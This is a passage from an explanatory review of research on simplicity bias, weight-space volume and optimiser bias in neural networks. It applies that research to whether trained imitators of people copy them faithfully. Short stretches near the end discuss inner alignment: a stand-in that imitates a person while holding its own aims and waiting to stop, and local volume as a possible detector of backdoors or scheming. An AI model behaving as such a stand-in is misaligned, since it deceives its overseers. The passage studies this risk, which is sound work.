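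Changing σw changes more than the prior, because SGD also starts from larger weights and may move differently from there. The paper's answer to this worry is a calculation that leaves SGD out. A function that gets a share ε of all rows wrong will match m randomly chosen training rows with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. To predict how complex the trained network's function will be, the researchers multiplied two quantities for each level of complexity K:

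P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

P(K) is the total prior probability of all functions of complexity K, which they estimated from 100 million random networks. They averaged over the five most accurate functions at each complexity, since the least accurate ones contribute almost nothing. P(K) depends only on the architecture and its random weights, while the average depends only on the data. For three targets, several training set sizes and both values of σw, the product of the two reproduced the main features of the distribution of complexities that SGD returned. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five made little difference.

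The researchers tested for the same pattern on images, training networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 CIFAR10 photographs. Error on new images rose as they increased σw or added layers. When they scrambled a quarter or half of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased networks had less of an advantage. They could not calculate the second factor for images, so their argument there relies on the results resembling those for seven inputs.

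### Why a bias of 2^−K is special

The σw = 8 network is strongly biased toward simple functions, but the bias is still too weak. Mingard and his co-authors estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The average function has a probability of 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest has a probability of roughly 3 × 10^−14.

The reason is that there are so many complex functions. Each additional bit of description doubles the number of describable functions, so there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. The probability of getting some function of complexity K is that number times the probability of each one. The table shows this product for biases of different strengths, treating the counts as exact.

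| Probability of each function | Total probability at complexity K | Total at K = 120 compared with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| the same for all | grows as 2^K | about 10^30 times larger |
| proportional to 2^(−0.9K) | grows as 2^(0.1K) | about 1,000 times larger |
| proportional to 2^(−K) | the same at every K | equal |
| proportional to 2^(−1.1K) | shrinks as 2^(−0.1K) | about 1,000 times smaller |

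Only a bias of 2^−K exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity K increases. A learner with a slightly weaker bias will mostly find complex functions, many of which fit the training rows by accident. A learner with a slightly stronger bias will have difficulty finding complex functions even when the target is one. When Mingard and his co-authors measured P(K), it was nearly flat for the σw = 1 network and tilted steeply towards complex functions for the σw = 8 network. Zipf's law, which Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to ReLU networks, describes the same balance, since it gives each doubling of the rank an equal share of the probability.

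A further experiment shows the effect of this balance. The researchers built learners that discard any function above a chosen limit of complexity, and gave them 100 training rows. All of them did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose beyond that, the error of a learner with no bias grew steadily, because it had more wrong functions to choose from. The error of the σw = 1 network hardly changed, much as if it had been given the target's rough complexity. In 10,000 samples, the σw = 1 network found only solutions with a Lempel-Ziv complexity below about 70, while the σw = 8 network found only solutions above that.

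The cancellation is approximate because K in these experiments is the Lempel-Ziv estimate. Mingard and his co-authors also couldn't make a network with a much stronger bias than 2^−K, so the last row of the table is largely untested.

### Solutions simpler than the target

After training, the strongly biased σw = 1 network's most common function was typically simpler than the target, while the σw = 8 network's functions were typically more complex. A flat P(K) before training therefore does not mean that the trained network's function matches the target's complexity.

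An idealised case shows how a strongly biased network can settle on too simple a function. Suppose a target function follows a short rule on 127 of its 128 rows and breaks it on one. Identifying the exceptional row takes 7 bits, because 2^7 = 128, so with a bias of exactly 2^−K the target has 1/128 of the prior probability of the bare rule. If the exception is among the 64 training rows, the bare rule no longer fits the data. If it is among the 64 hidden rows, both functions fit, and the bare rule remains 128 times as probable as the target.

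Other functions also fit the training data, such as those that break the rule on a different hidden row, or on two or three. When all of these are counted, the bare rule has about half the posterior probability and the true target about 0.4 per cent. The most likely outcome is a network that gets 63 of the 64 hidden rows right and fails on the one where the target breaks the rule. A test on a random sample of hidden rows would probably miss this error.

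More data reduces the problem. In the calculations for the seven-input networks, the functions that training was likely to find clustered more tightly around the target's complexity as the training set grew. In the idealised case, training on 120 rows leaves only a 1 in 16 chance that the exception stays hidden. But a person can face far more situations than any training set could cover, so most of the rare exceptions in that person's behaviour would remain hidden from an imitator. On this view of training, the imitator would reproduce the person's regular habits and smooth over the exceptions it had never seen. These omissions would make it a slightly unfaithful copy, but nothing in these experiments involves a network that pursues aims of its own.

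### How much data guess-and-check needs

The experiments show a preference for simple functions, but they don't show how many examples a network needs before that preference leads it to the right function. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) answer this for guess-and-check in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They call the target function the teacher and assume that some setting of the network's weights computes it. Let p be the probability that a random draw of weights reproduces the teacher exactly.

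Their proof imagines that someone writes down the whole sequence of random networks before seeing any data. On average, a perfect copy of the target first appears after 1/p draws. Guess-and-check stops at the first network that fits the data, and a perfect copy always fits, so the search effectively chooses from a list of about 1/p candidates. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs has a probability of at most e^(−εN) of passing N training examples. With 1/p candidates on the list, the probability that any bad one passes is at most e^(−εN)/p. This is small once N exceeds roughly ln(1/p)/ε. The exact result, which allows for the random length of the list, is that the chosen network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

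N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

Suppose the aim is an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If random weights reproduce the target once in a trillion draws, about 390 examples are enough. If they do so once in a trillion trillion draws, about 660 are enough, although finding the target by random draws would take a trillion times as long. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that random weights reproduce the target. If the bias makes p equal to 2^−K, where K is the length of the target's description, the number of examples grows in proportion to K.

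Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) recount in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Berchenko had studied an equivalent procedure under the name "naive algorithm". They describe 1/p as the effective size of the set of functions available to the network, however many weights it has.

Buzaglo and his co-authors also estimate p by counting. A network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units, one output and no threshold terms has 101,000 weights. Suppose each weight can take one of four values, including zero, and a network with five hidden units can compute the target. The large network computes the target too if five of its units copy the small network's units and the other 995 have output weights of zero. This fixes the 500 input weights of the five copied units and all 1,000 output weights. The remaining 99,500 weights can take any of the four values, because they feed units that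 don't affect the output.

The probability of such a draw is 4^(−1500), or 2^(−3000), so p is at least that large. By the formula, about 21,000 examples guarantee an error below 10 per cent. A standard guarantee that counts all 101,000 weights would require about 1.4 million. In this calculation, the bias arises because a function that needs few units leaves most of the weights free, which gives it a large volume. Buzaglo and colleagues extend the count to deeper and convolutional networks. They get similar results for networks with one hidden layer and continuous weights if the training examples are far enough from the boundaries of the target's units.

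The guarantee covers nearly all the weights that fit, as well as the average draw. For a typical training set, the share of fitting weight space with an error above ε shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. This proves the volume hypothesis, the claim that most of the weights that fit the data also generalise well, for targets that a small network can compute. Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias and not an explanation by itself. Whether a function generalises well depends on the target, whereas P(f) is fixed before the target is chosen.

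For real tasks, no one knows how small the teacher could be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their formula would account for the error of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection if a teacher with about 159,000 weights existed. They cannot check whether one does, because training small networks directly is much harder than training large ones. The proof also covers only error on inputs from the same source as the training data, so an imitator could satisfy the guarantee and still behave differently from its target in circumstances that the training data never included.

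### Predicting error from P(S)

The probability p is usually unknown, since calculating it requires knowing the target. P(S) is easier to estimate, and the PAC-Bayes bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to digits and photographs uses it in place of p. The bound's full name is the marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound, after another name for P(S). Without its small correction terms, it is

P(S) ≲ e^(−mε), or equivalently ε ≲ ln(1/P(S)) / m

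where m is the number of training examples and ε is the error on new inputs. In words, the easier it is for random weights to fit a training set of a given size, the lower the error that guess-and-check can be expected to make on new inputs.

The formula is easier to understand if the examples arrive one at a time. P(S) is then a product of m probabilities, each the probability that a network fitted by guess-and-check to the earlier examples gets the next one right. If the learner's error only falls as examples accumulate, each of these probabilities is on average at most 1 − ε, where ε is the final error. The product is therefore at most about (1 − ε)^m, which is close to e^(−mε) when ε is small. A high P(S) means that the learner was already predicting well before it had seen all the examples.

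The target fits the data, so P(S) is at least p, and a guarantee based on P(S) is in this respect at least as strong as one based on p. However, Buzaglo and colleagues note that the usual PAC-Bayes version covers only the average over many draws, while theirs covers a single draw.

Valle-Pérez and Louis developed the bound in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020). They found that it predicts the learning curves of networks trained with SGD, or how error falls as the training set grows, even though the proof covers only the posterior. They attribute this to the close match between how often SGD finds each function and that function's posterior probability. They calculate P(S) from a Gaussian process, so the prediction uses no property of SGD, but it still reflects differences between architectures and between simple and complex data.

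However, a bound of this kind only limits how large the error can be, and a network with a higher bound may still make fewer errors. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) acknowledges that a higher P(S) gives a stronger guarantee but concludes that the best PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning have only a limited connection to P(S) or to actual performance on new data. The success with learning curves is therefore better evidence for the Oxford group's view than the bound itself.

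Their remaining evidence comes from methods that do not use SGD. In the supplement, Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out that Gaussian processes and related methods built from infinitely wide networks predict nearly as well as trained networks on standard image collections. These methods can also memorise random labels, so their success needs explaining too, and SGD cannot be the explanation. Small batches, by comparison, improve accuracy by up to about 5 per cent. The infinitely wide versions lack feature learning, in which a network of ordinary size changes its internal representation of the data during training. In the 2025 paper, they accept that SGD probably makes feature learning possible, and that feature learning helps networks outperform the infinitely wide versions on large datasets.

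The supplement also states that showing SGD is the main cause would require evidence that other ways of finding solutions that fit the training data lead to functions that generalise significantly worse. Researchers who have directly compared random sampling with SGD disagree about whether the functions found by sampling generalise significantly worse.

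## The view that the optimizer does much of the selecting

Guess-and-check stops at the first weights that fit the training data. Gradient descent reaches a fit through many small steps and usually continues long afterwards. This could make it favour some fitting solutions over others, regardless of how much weight space each fills. Pakman and colleagues describe this implicit bias of the optimiser as the prevailing explanation of why overparameterised networks predict new data well. Researchers have studied two mechanisms in detail: the order in which networks learn patterns, and a drift towards solutions with large margins or low rank.

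### Simple patterns first

Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017, as Pakman and his co-authors recount, that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. The usual explanation starts from a model whose output is linear in its weights, which very wide networks resemble during training. The model's error on the training data then splits into separate patterns, and each step of gradient descent multiplies the error remaining in a pattern by

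1 − ηλ

Here η is the step size, and λ measures how strongly small changes to the weights move the output along that pattern. With η = 0.1, about 0.5 per cent of the error remains after 50 steps for a pattern with λ = 1, and about 95 per cent for a pattern with λ = 0.01. In ReLU networks, the patterns with large λ are generally the low-frequency ones, which change slowly from one input to the next. The network therefore fits the broad shape of the data long before the details.

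This helps most when some labels are wrong. Early in training, the network follows the smooth rule that fits most examples and disagrees with the wrong labels, so developers who stop then get the rule without the noise. Guess-and-check has no such stage because it accepts only networks that fit every label, including the wrong ones. The Oxford group's test with noisy labels suggests that the benefit can disappear if training continues until the network fits everything.

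Gradient descent makes a network learn some patterns before others, but the architecture largely determines which come first, since λ depends on the architecture and the starting weights. This weakens the order of learning as evidence for the optimiser's role. Gradient training also failed to make the unbiased network built by Teney and colleagues predict new data well.

### Large margins and low rank

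The margin of a training example is its distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes. With two classes, the cross-entropy error on an example is log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the network's score in favour of the correct label. This error never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps raising the scores after every answer is correct. An example's influence on the next step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), which is about 0.12 for a score of 2 and 0.00005 for a score of 10. The examples with the lowest scores therefore dominate each step, and training pushes the boundary away from them.

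Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, when a flat boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the boundary with the largest margin. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists later proofs of convergence to large-margin solutions in other settings. Guess-and-check has no such tendency, because it accepts the first boundary that gets every training example right, even if the boundary almost touches some of them.

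The low-rank results concern networks that multiply matrices without a nonlinear step between them. A matrix has rank one if every row is a multiple of a single row, and higher rank if it takes several such matrices added together to produce it. A table of film ratings, with a row for each viewer, would have rank one if every viewer gave the same ratings scaled up or down by their generosity. When the rank is low, a few known entries can determine the rest.

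Gradient descent on a product of matrices finds low-rank solutions because the factors that represent a pattern grow at a rate proportional to their current size and to the pattern's strength in the data. If one pattern is twice as strong as another and both start from tiny weights, the weaker pattern's factors grow only about 32-fold in the time the stronger pattern's factors grow a thousandfold. If the strong patterns are enough to fit the data, training ends before the weak ones have grown much. Arora and colleagues showed this tendency in 2019 and argued that no explicit penalty on the weights fully reproduces it.

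These theorems cover simplified networks. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that researchers mostly proved them case by case, and that many of the proofs assume training converges. Later work linked the effect to training settings. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) cites Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that SGD with large steps leads to low-rank features, and Geiping and colleagues, who found that gradient descent without random batches can perform comparably to SGD if it includes an explicit penalty.

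Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, doubt that such results explain why networks generalise, because each result concerns a particular pairing of optimiser and error measure, while networks predict well across many. A comparison with a method that does not use gradients avoids this problem.

### Random sampling with a handful of images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, put forward the volume hypothesis and tested it by training networks without gradients. One method was guess-and-check with uniformly random weights. Another, Pattern Search, tries changes to the weights and is guided by the resulting error. These methods are practical only with very little training data. Chiang and colleagues found that, with so little data, the methods matched SGD's accuracy on new examples. They concluded that the choice of optimiser matters little.

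Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the match between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. They gave LeNet, a small convolutional network, 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s, and for each method collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD got 83.6 per cent of new images right and guess-and-check 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, scaled to suit the size of each layer, SGD got 96.3 per cent right, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed.

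The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guess-and-check. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of Chiang et al.'s ReLU network by ten multiplies the outputs by ten and leaves every answer the same. But when SGD starts from large weights, the outputs are large, so the cross-entropy error is almost zero as soon as the answers are correct. The gradients then almost vanish, and training effectively stops while the margins are still small. Chiang et al. had in effect compared random sampling with an optimiser that had stalled.

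The dispute over loss normalisation is about how to compare networks that all make zero training errors. Raw cross-entropy error is unsuitable because scaling up the weights can shrink it. Chiang and colleagues divided each network's scores by the product of its layers' sizes, where a layer's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and then compared networks with similar normalised error. Peleg and Hein object that this product is only a loose upper limit on how steeply the scores can change, and that the looseness differs between narrow and wide networks. They instead divided by the steepest slope they could measure on the training and test images.

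Randomly sampled networks got better with width at a fixed level of the original measure, but worse at a fixed level of the new one. Because this result depended on the measure, Peleg and Hein based their main findings on average accuracy, which needs no normalisation. By that standard, widening the network improved SGD but barely changed guess-and-check. The chance that random weights fit the data also stayed the same, which fits the argument of Valle Pérez and colleagues about extra weights. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and made SGD either worse or no better, which suggests that the architecture is responsible for the effect of depth.

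Another experiment started SGD from weights found by guess-and-check. Although the network already made no training errors, further training improved its accuracy on new images in almost every case. So with 16 training images, the solutions that SGD reaches occupy only a small part of the weight space that fits the training data. Larger margins explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. When Peleg and Hein ran SGD from a good starting point and stopped after one pass through the data, its normalised errors resembled those of random sampling, but it still predicted new images better at any given level of normalised error.

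Training length may explain part of the conflict between Peleg and Hein and the Oxford group. The Oxford group stopped SGD at its first pass without errors, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes, which gives the margins more time to grow. Peleg and Hein also argue that the Oxford group's infinite-width approximation does not apply to practical networks. Their tests had two classes and at most 32 training images, while the Oxford group's main test had 10,000. The compute needed to sample networks grows exponentially with the number of examples, and coin flips match 32 labels only once in about 4.3 billion tries.

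### Estimating volume instead of sampling it

Physicists had a way around this problem, since they often need to count states of a system that are too rare to find by chance. They call the logarithm of the number or volume of states entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied the idea to a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among weights that fitted the training points, those with high accuracy on new points took up the most volume.

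Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the method to several kinds of task with between 40 and 2,500 training points. Among weights with low training error, they estimated how much volume corresponds to each level of performance on new data. In many of the tasks, the level with the most volume matched or beat the one SGD reached. The 2026 journal version adds that the advantage is more pronounced in narrow networks. In the 2025 tests, it faded when the network was 1,000 units wide. The network for handwritten digits had only 362 weights and 250 training images, so its data constrained it far more tightly than is the case for most modern networks.

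Some of the same researchers found that the optimiser's influence is harmful in a case of grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it predicts new data well. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare the network to a liquid that cools too fast and sets as a disordered glass. In their account, gradient-based training quickly traps the network in solutions that fit but do not generalise, although solutions that do generalise fill more space. They removed the delay with their own optimiser, which uses ideas from the physics of volume estimation.

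### The Wang-Landau experiment

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Their 2026 experiment covers the range between the 32 images of Peleg and Hein and the thousands of points in the largest tests by Yang and colleagues. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has exactly 2^N possible settings. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Guess-and-check is most likely to produce the test accuracy that has the largest count among settings with no training errors.

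With at least 75,958 weights, nobody can check every setting. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which two physicists published in 2001 for counting the states of a physical system at each energy, estimates the counts with a random walk. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, had applied it to networks with binary weights, but only to count them by training error. Pakman and his co-authors used it for both accuracies, in these steps:

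1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair of accuracies, start a tally of visits at zero, and choose a factor f = e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine.
3. Compute the training accuracy A′ and test accuracy Q′ of the changed network.
4. Keep the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), and otherwise undo it.
5. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by f, and add one to its tally.
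6. When the tally is nearly flat, meaning for instance that the least visited pair has at least 80 per cent of the average number of visits, reset the tally, replace f by its square root and continue.

The rule in step 4 steers the walk away from accuracies with a high estimated count. Suppose 1,000 settings share one pair of accuracies and only one setting has another pair. An ordinary random walk would spend about 1,000 times as long at the common pair. But each visit raises that pair's estimate, so the walk rejects more and more moves back to it. Visits even out when the estimates reach the true ratio of 1,000 to 1. Smaller values of f then refine the estimates, and the algorithm stops when the logarithm of f has fallen from 1 to 1/131,072.

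To save time, Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies into overlapping regions, gave each region its own walk on a separate graphics processor, and let neighbouring walks swap networks. They covered only the top six levels of training accuracy and a ten-percentage-point band of test accuracy around the peak. Each step still required testing the network on the full training set and 10,000 test images. The slowest run made 969 million steps per walk and took 645 hours, almost 27 days.

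The experiment used three networks: a base network with one convolutional layer and two ordinary layers, another with a second convolutional layer, and a third with a hidden layer twice as wide and 151,862 weights. The researchers trained each on 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing photographs. Both have ten classes. For comparison, they trained the same networks with gradients, using a method that stores a finely adjustable number for each weight but uses only the number's sign to compute the network's output. They did this both with the whole training set at every step (full-batch gradient descent) and with small batches (SGD).

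With 30 MNIST images, the base network reached 28.5 per cent accuracy by random sampling and 58.7 per cent by full-batch gradient descent. With 300 images the figures were 66.6 and 83.2 per cent, and with 600 images they were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The table gives gradient training's lead over random sampling in percentage points.

| Images | Network | Full-batch, 30 | Full-batch, 300 | Full-batch, 600 | SGD, 30 | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
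|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

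Every lead shrank between 30 and 300 training images. Between 300 and 600, eight of the twelve shrank and four grew slightly or moderately, but none closed. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the volume effects of the architecture emerge as data accumulate. With 30 images, the networks that fit differ widely in how well they predict new images, and gradient training reaches unusually good ones. With more images, the networks that fit cluster more tightly around the most common level of performance.

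The size of the remaining lead depends on the measure. With the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Some shrinking of the difference in percentage points is expected as both methods improve towards 100 per cent accuracy.

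The amount of data also cannot fully explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues found a volume advantage on MNIST with 250 images, fewer than the 600 at which Pakman and his co-authors still found a clear advantage for gradient training. The experiments differ much more in the number of images per weight, which is about 0.7 in the network of 362 weights and less than 0.01 in the binary networks. Perhaps volume predicts what SGD finds only when the data leave a network little freedom, but none of these experiments varied the numbers of images and weights separately over a wide range.

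In a related experiment, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) studied why training on a small dataset never finds the better solutions found with more data, even though those solutions also fit the small dataset. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, they trained models on datasets of many sizes and measured how the volumes of their solutions change. The volume hypothesis suggests that training misses the better solutions because, on the small dataset, solutions that generalise less well fill more space. More data would then help by changing which solutions have the largest volume.

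### What theory predicts for wide and deep networks

Experiments differ on how network size affects random sampling. Peleg and Hein found that width had no effect and depth was harmful. In the binary networks, extra width helped slightly in five of six comparisons, and extra depth had mixed effects.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves results for matrix factorisation, in which the network is a product of matrices and has to recover a low-rank matrix from partial measurements. As the layers widen, guess-and-check gets worse until it does no better than chance, while gradient descent still recovers the matrix. Adding more layers makes guess-and-check better. The behaviour of random matrices makes both results plausible. Each entry in the product of two very wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, so the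 entries behave almost like independent random numbers, and knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so it already has roughly the low-rank structure of the matrix to be recovered.

This is a clear case in which the optimiser does the selecting, although the network is much simpler than those in practical use. The theorem does not contradict the guarantee by Buzaglo and colleagues for random networks. Madhow and Wang extend that guarantee to ReLU networks of any depth with continuous weights between fixed limits. If a small network of width w and depth d computes the target closely enough, random weights that fit n examples in a network of width W and depth D have an error of at most roughly

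w d W D / n

where the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. For a fixed target, a network ten times as wide needs about ten times as many examples for the same guarantee. With a fixed number of examples, the guarantee becomes empty as the network widens, which leaves room for the failure that Alexander and colleagues prove.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt m of the training labels. The bound becomes W(wD + m)d / n, so if 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, they contribute 0.01 × W × d by themselves. Ignoring constants, that term exceeds 1 once the network is more than 100 units wide, and the bound then rules out nothing. The proof shows that randomly chosen solutions that fit the training data can tolerate some label noise, but the bound is not useful for wide networks trained on noisy data.

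### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Although it is impossible to count every network that fits a language model's training data, the space around one trained network can be measured. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines a network's local volume as the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall in a region around the trained weights where the network's behaviour barely changes. The predictions of any network in the region must diverge from the original's by less than 0.01 nats on average, a small amount on a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. The straight line from the trained weights to any point in the region must also stay inside the region.

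Their algorithm picks a random direction, moves the weights along it, and finds the distance r at which the behaviour has changed too much. With N weights, the ordinary volume of the region is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. That average is very hard to estimate because a few rare directions determine it, and a sample will almost certainly miss them. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction that extends 1 per cent farther than another contributes about 10^14,700 times as much.

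Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by using records that the optimiser Adam keeps during training. For each weight, Adam stores a running average of the squared gradient, and a weight with a small average can probably move far without much effect. The algorithm samples such directions more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. This raised the estimates greatly, which is an improvement because the method is very unlikely to overestimate by much. They still do not know how close the estimates are to the true values.

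For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000. The model's local volume shrank during training, as one would expect if the network was acquiring more information. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 while rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set of photographs. This "poisoned" classifier still fitted its training data but predicted new images worse, and it ended with a smaller local volume than a normally trained one. Its volume had been the larger of the two until around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned classifier began to overfit.

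These results are consistent with the volume hypothesis but do not test it directly. They cover only one region around each network, although other regions may compute the same function, and they do not measure how often training reaches that region. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples weights exactly as the posterior would, is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent concentrates the weights within a region fastest along the steepest directions. They think it more plausible that the chance of ending in a region is proportional to the probability that the starting weights fall in it. To test this, they propose estimating the share of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. They also hope that local volume could eventually help reveal hidden behaviour such as backdoors or scheming.

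### What nobody has tested in large language models

Nobody has compared gradient training with random sampling on a whole language model. Guess-and-check is infeasible at the probabilities estimated for Pythia, and the Wang-Landau runs needed hundreds of millions of checks even on networks with at most 151,862 weights. Yang and colleagues included a language task in their experiments, but they trained only a small final section on top of a language-processing network whose weights they kept fixed.

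Even the definition of a fitting solution does not carry over easily to language models. A digit has one correct label, but a sentence can continue in many ways, so a model that predicts text well still has some error on its training data. Researchers would have to choose how much error counts as fitting, and the comparison could depend on that choice. Language models are also usually trained with variants of Adam rather than plain SGD. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that such optimisers partly undo the architecture's bias towards simple functions, because they adjust the step size for each weight. They offer this untested idea as an explanation for reports that adaptive optimisers often generalise worse.

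Developers often train an imitator by adjusting a language model that has already learned from a lot of text. Its starting weights are far from random, so P(f) for random weights is no longer the right baseline. The relevant test would be to make random changes to the existing model, keep the versions that reproduce the target's training answers, and check whether they behave like the gradient-trained model on other inputs. None of the experiments described here included this test for a language model.

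## The view that the simplest imitator is a faithful copy

Nobody has measured how much of weight space faithful copies of a person would fill, or how much compressed substitutes would fill. Researchers who expect training to produce a faithful copy argue from description length instead. They assume that training favours the shortest computation that fits the data, as the Oxford group's results suggest for small networks, and ask what that computation is when the data come from a person.

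### The shortest description of the data

Suppose someone wants to store a person's answers to a long series of questions in as few bits as possible. They could compress each answer directly, at perhaps 1,000 bits apiece. Or they could store a program that behaves like the person, plus the details of each answer that the program leaves to chance. If the program takes 10^9 bits and each answer then needs 200 more, the second method takes fewer bits after 1.25 million answers. These figures are invented, but in any such comparison the program's length counts only once. No model predicts the answers better on average than a correct model of the person, so with enough answers any less accurate description ends up longer.

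An imitator with aims of its own has to predict the answers as well as the copy does, or training would correct it. On this view, it therefore needs everything the copy contains, plus a statement of its aims, the reasoning that leads it to imitate for now, and some way to recognise when to stop. If these extras take 100 bits, a bias of 2^−K makes this imitator about 10^30 times less probable than the copy.

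The weak point of this view is its assumption that a stand-in, a model that imitates a person while having its own aims, must contain the faithful copy. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) describes this reasoning as "exactly wrong". It argues that nobody knows how to prove that a model with aims must be more complex than one without, and that a proof would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces a model with aims other than the intended ones. A stand-in might work out what a person would do from more general knowledge, without storing a description of that person.

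It is also unclear what the copy would be a copy of. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, says he thinks a model trained on examples of someone trying to be nice would be more likely to learn the physical process that produced the examples than a general habit of niceness. That process includes the person, but also the typing and recording of the answers. If the people who record the data make regular mistakes, the best predictor reproduces those mistakes. This supports the claim that training finds the source of the data, but the source may differ from the person the developers had in mind.

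### What a Bayesian predictor can lose

The argument has an exact form for a predictor that keeps many candidate models and averages their predictions. Each model ν starts with a weight w(ν), and the weights add up to one. The predictor gives a whole record of answers x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x)

where ν(x) is the probability of the record according to model ν. The usual penalty for a prediction is the log-loss, which is −log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to the answer that actually came. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 costs about 10. Since the probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its successive answers, the total log-loss is −log2 ξ(x).

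Now suppose that one of the models, μ, is the target itself, with weight w. The sum contains the term w μ(x), and none of the other terms is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x)

and taking logarithms gives

−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 μ(x) + log2(1/w)

The left side is the predictor's total loss, and −log2 μ(x) is the total loss of someone who knew the target exactly. The first exceeds the second by at most log2(1/w) bits on every record, and therefore also in expectation. If the target starts with 1/8 of the weight, the predictor loses at most 3 extra bits in total, however many predictions it makes.

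One such set of models, from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), contains every program that computes a way of acting, each weighted in proportion to 2 to the power of minus its length. The extra loss, summed over all predictions, is then roughly the length of the target's shortest program.

Suppose that this description takes 10^9 bits and that the predictor makes 10^12 predictions. The extra loss then averages at most 0.001 bit per prediction, which would be very hard to notice. However, the bound limits only the total, so the loss could be concentrated on a few important inputs. Giving the target's actual answer a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits of loss. The bound would therefore allow about 50 million such errors, or one in every 20,000 predictions.

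The loss could concentrate in this way because of how a Bayesian predictor learns. A model that has matched the target on every answer so far keeps its initial weight relative to the target. Suppose that such models together have 999 times the target's weight, and that they all depart from it on the same input. The predictor then gives the target's answer a probability of about 0.001. This adds only about 10 bits to the loss, and the models lose almost all their weight afterwards, but the predictor has already acted on their predictions.

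Ordinary training also produces one network, not a weighted average of many. Cohen and colleagues note that when a predictor follows only the single most probable model, the limit on its errors tends to grow in proportion to 1/w instead of log(1/w), where w is the target's weight. For a weight of 2^−30, log₂(1/w) is 30 and 1/w is about a billion.

### Asking the person when the models disagree

Cohen and his co-authors designed an imitator that deals with rare, important errors by asking for help. It keeps a posterior over models of the person, and uses only the models whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the models ranked at or above them. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first action with probability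 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it lets the person decide and learns from the decision.

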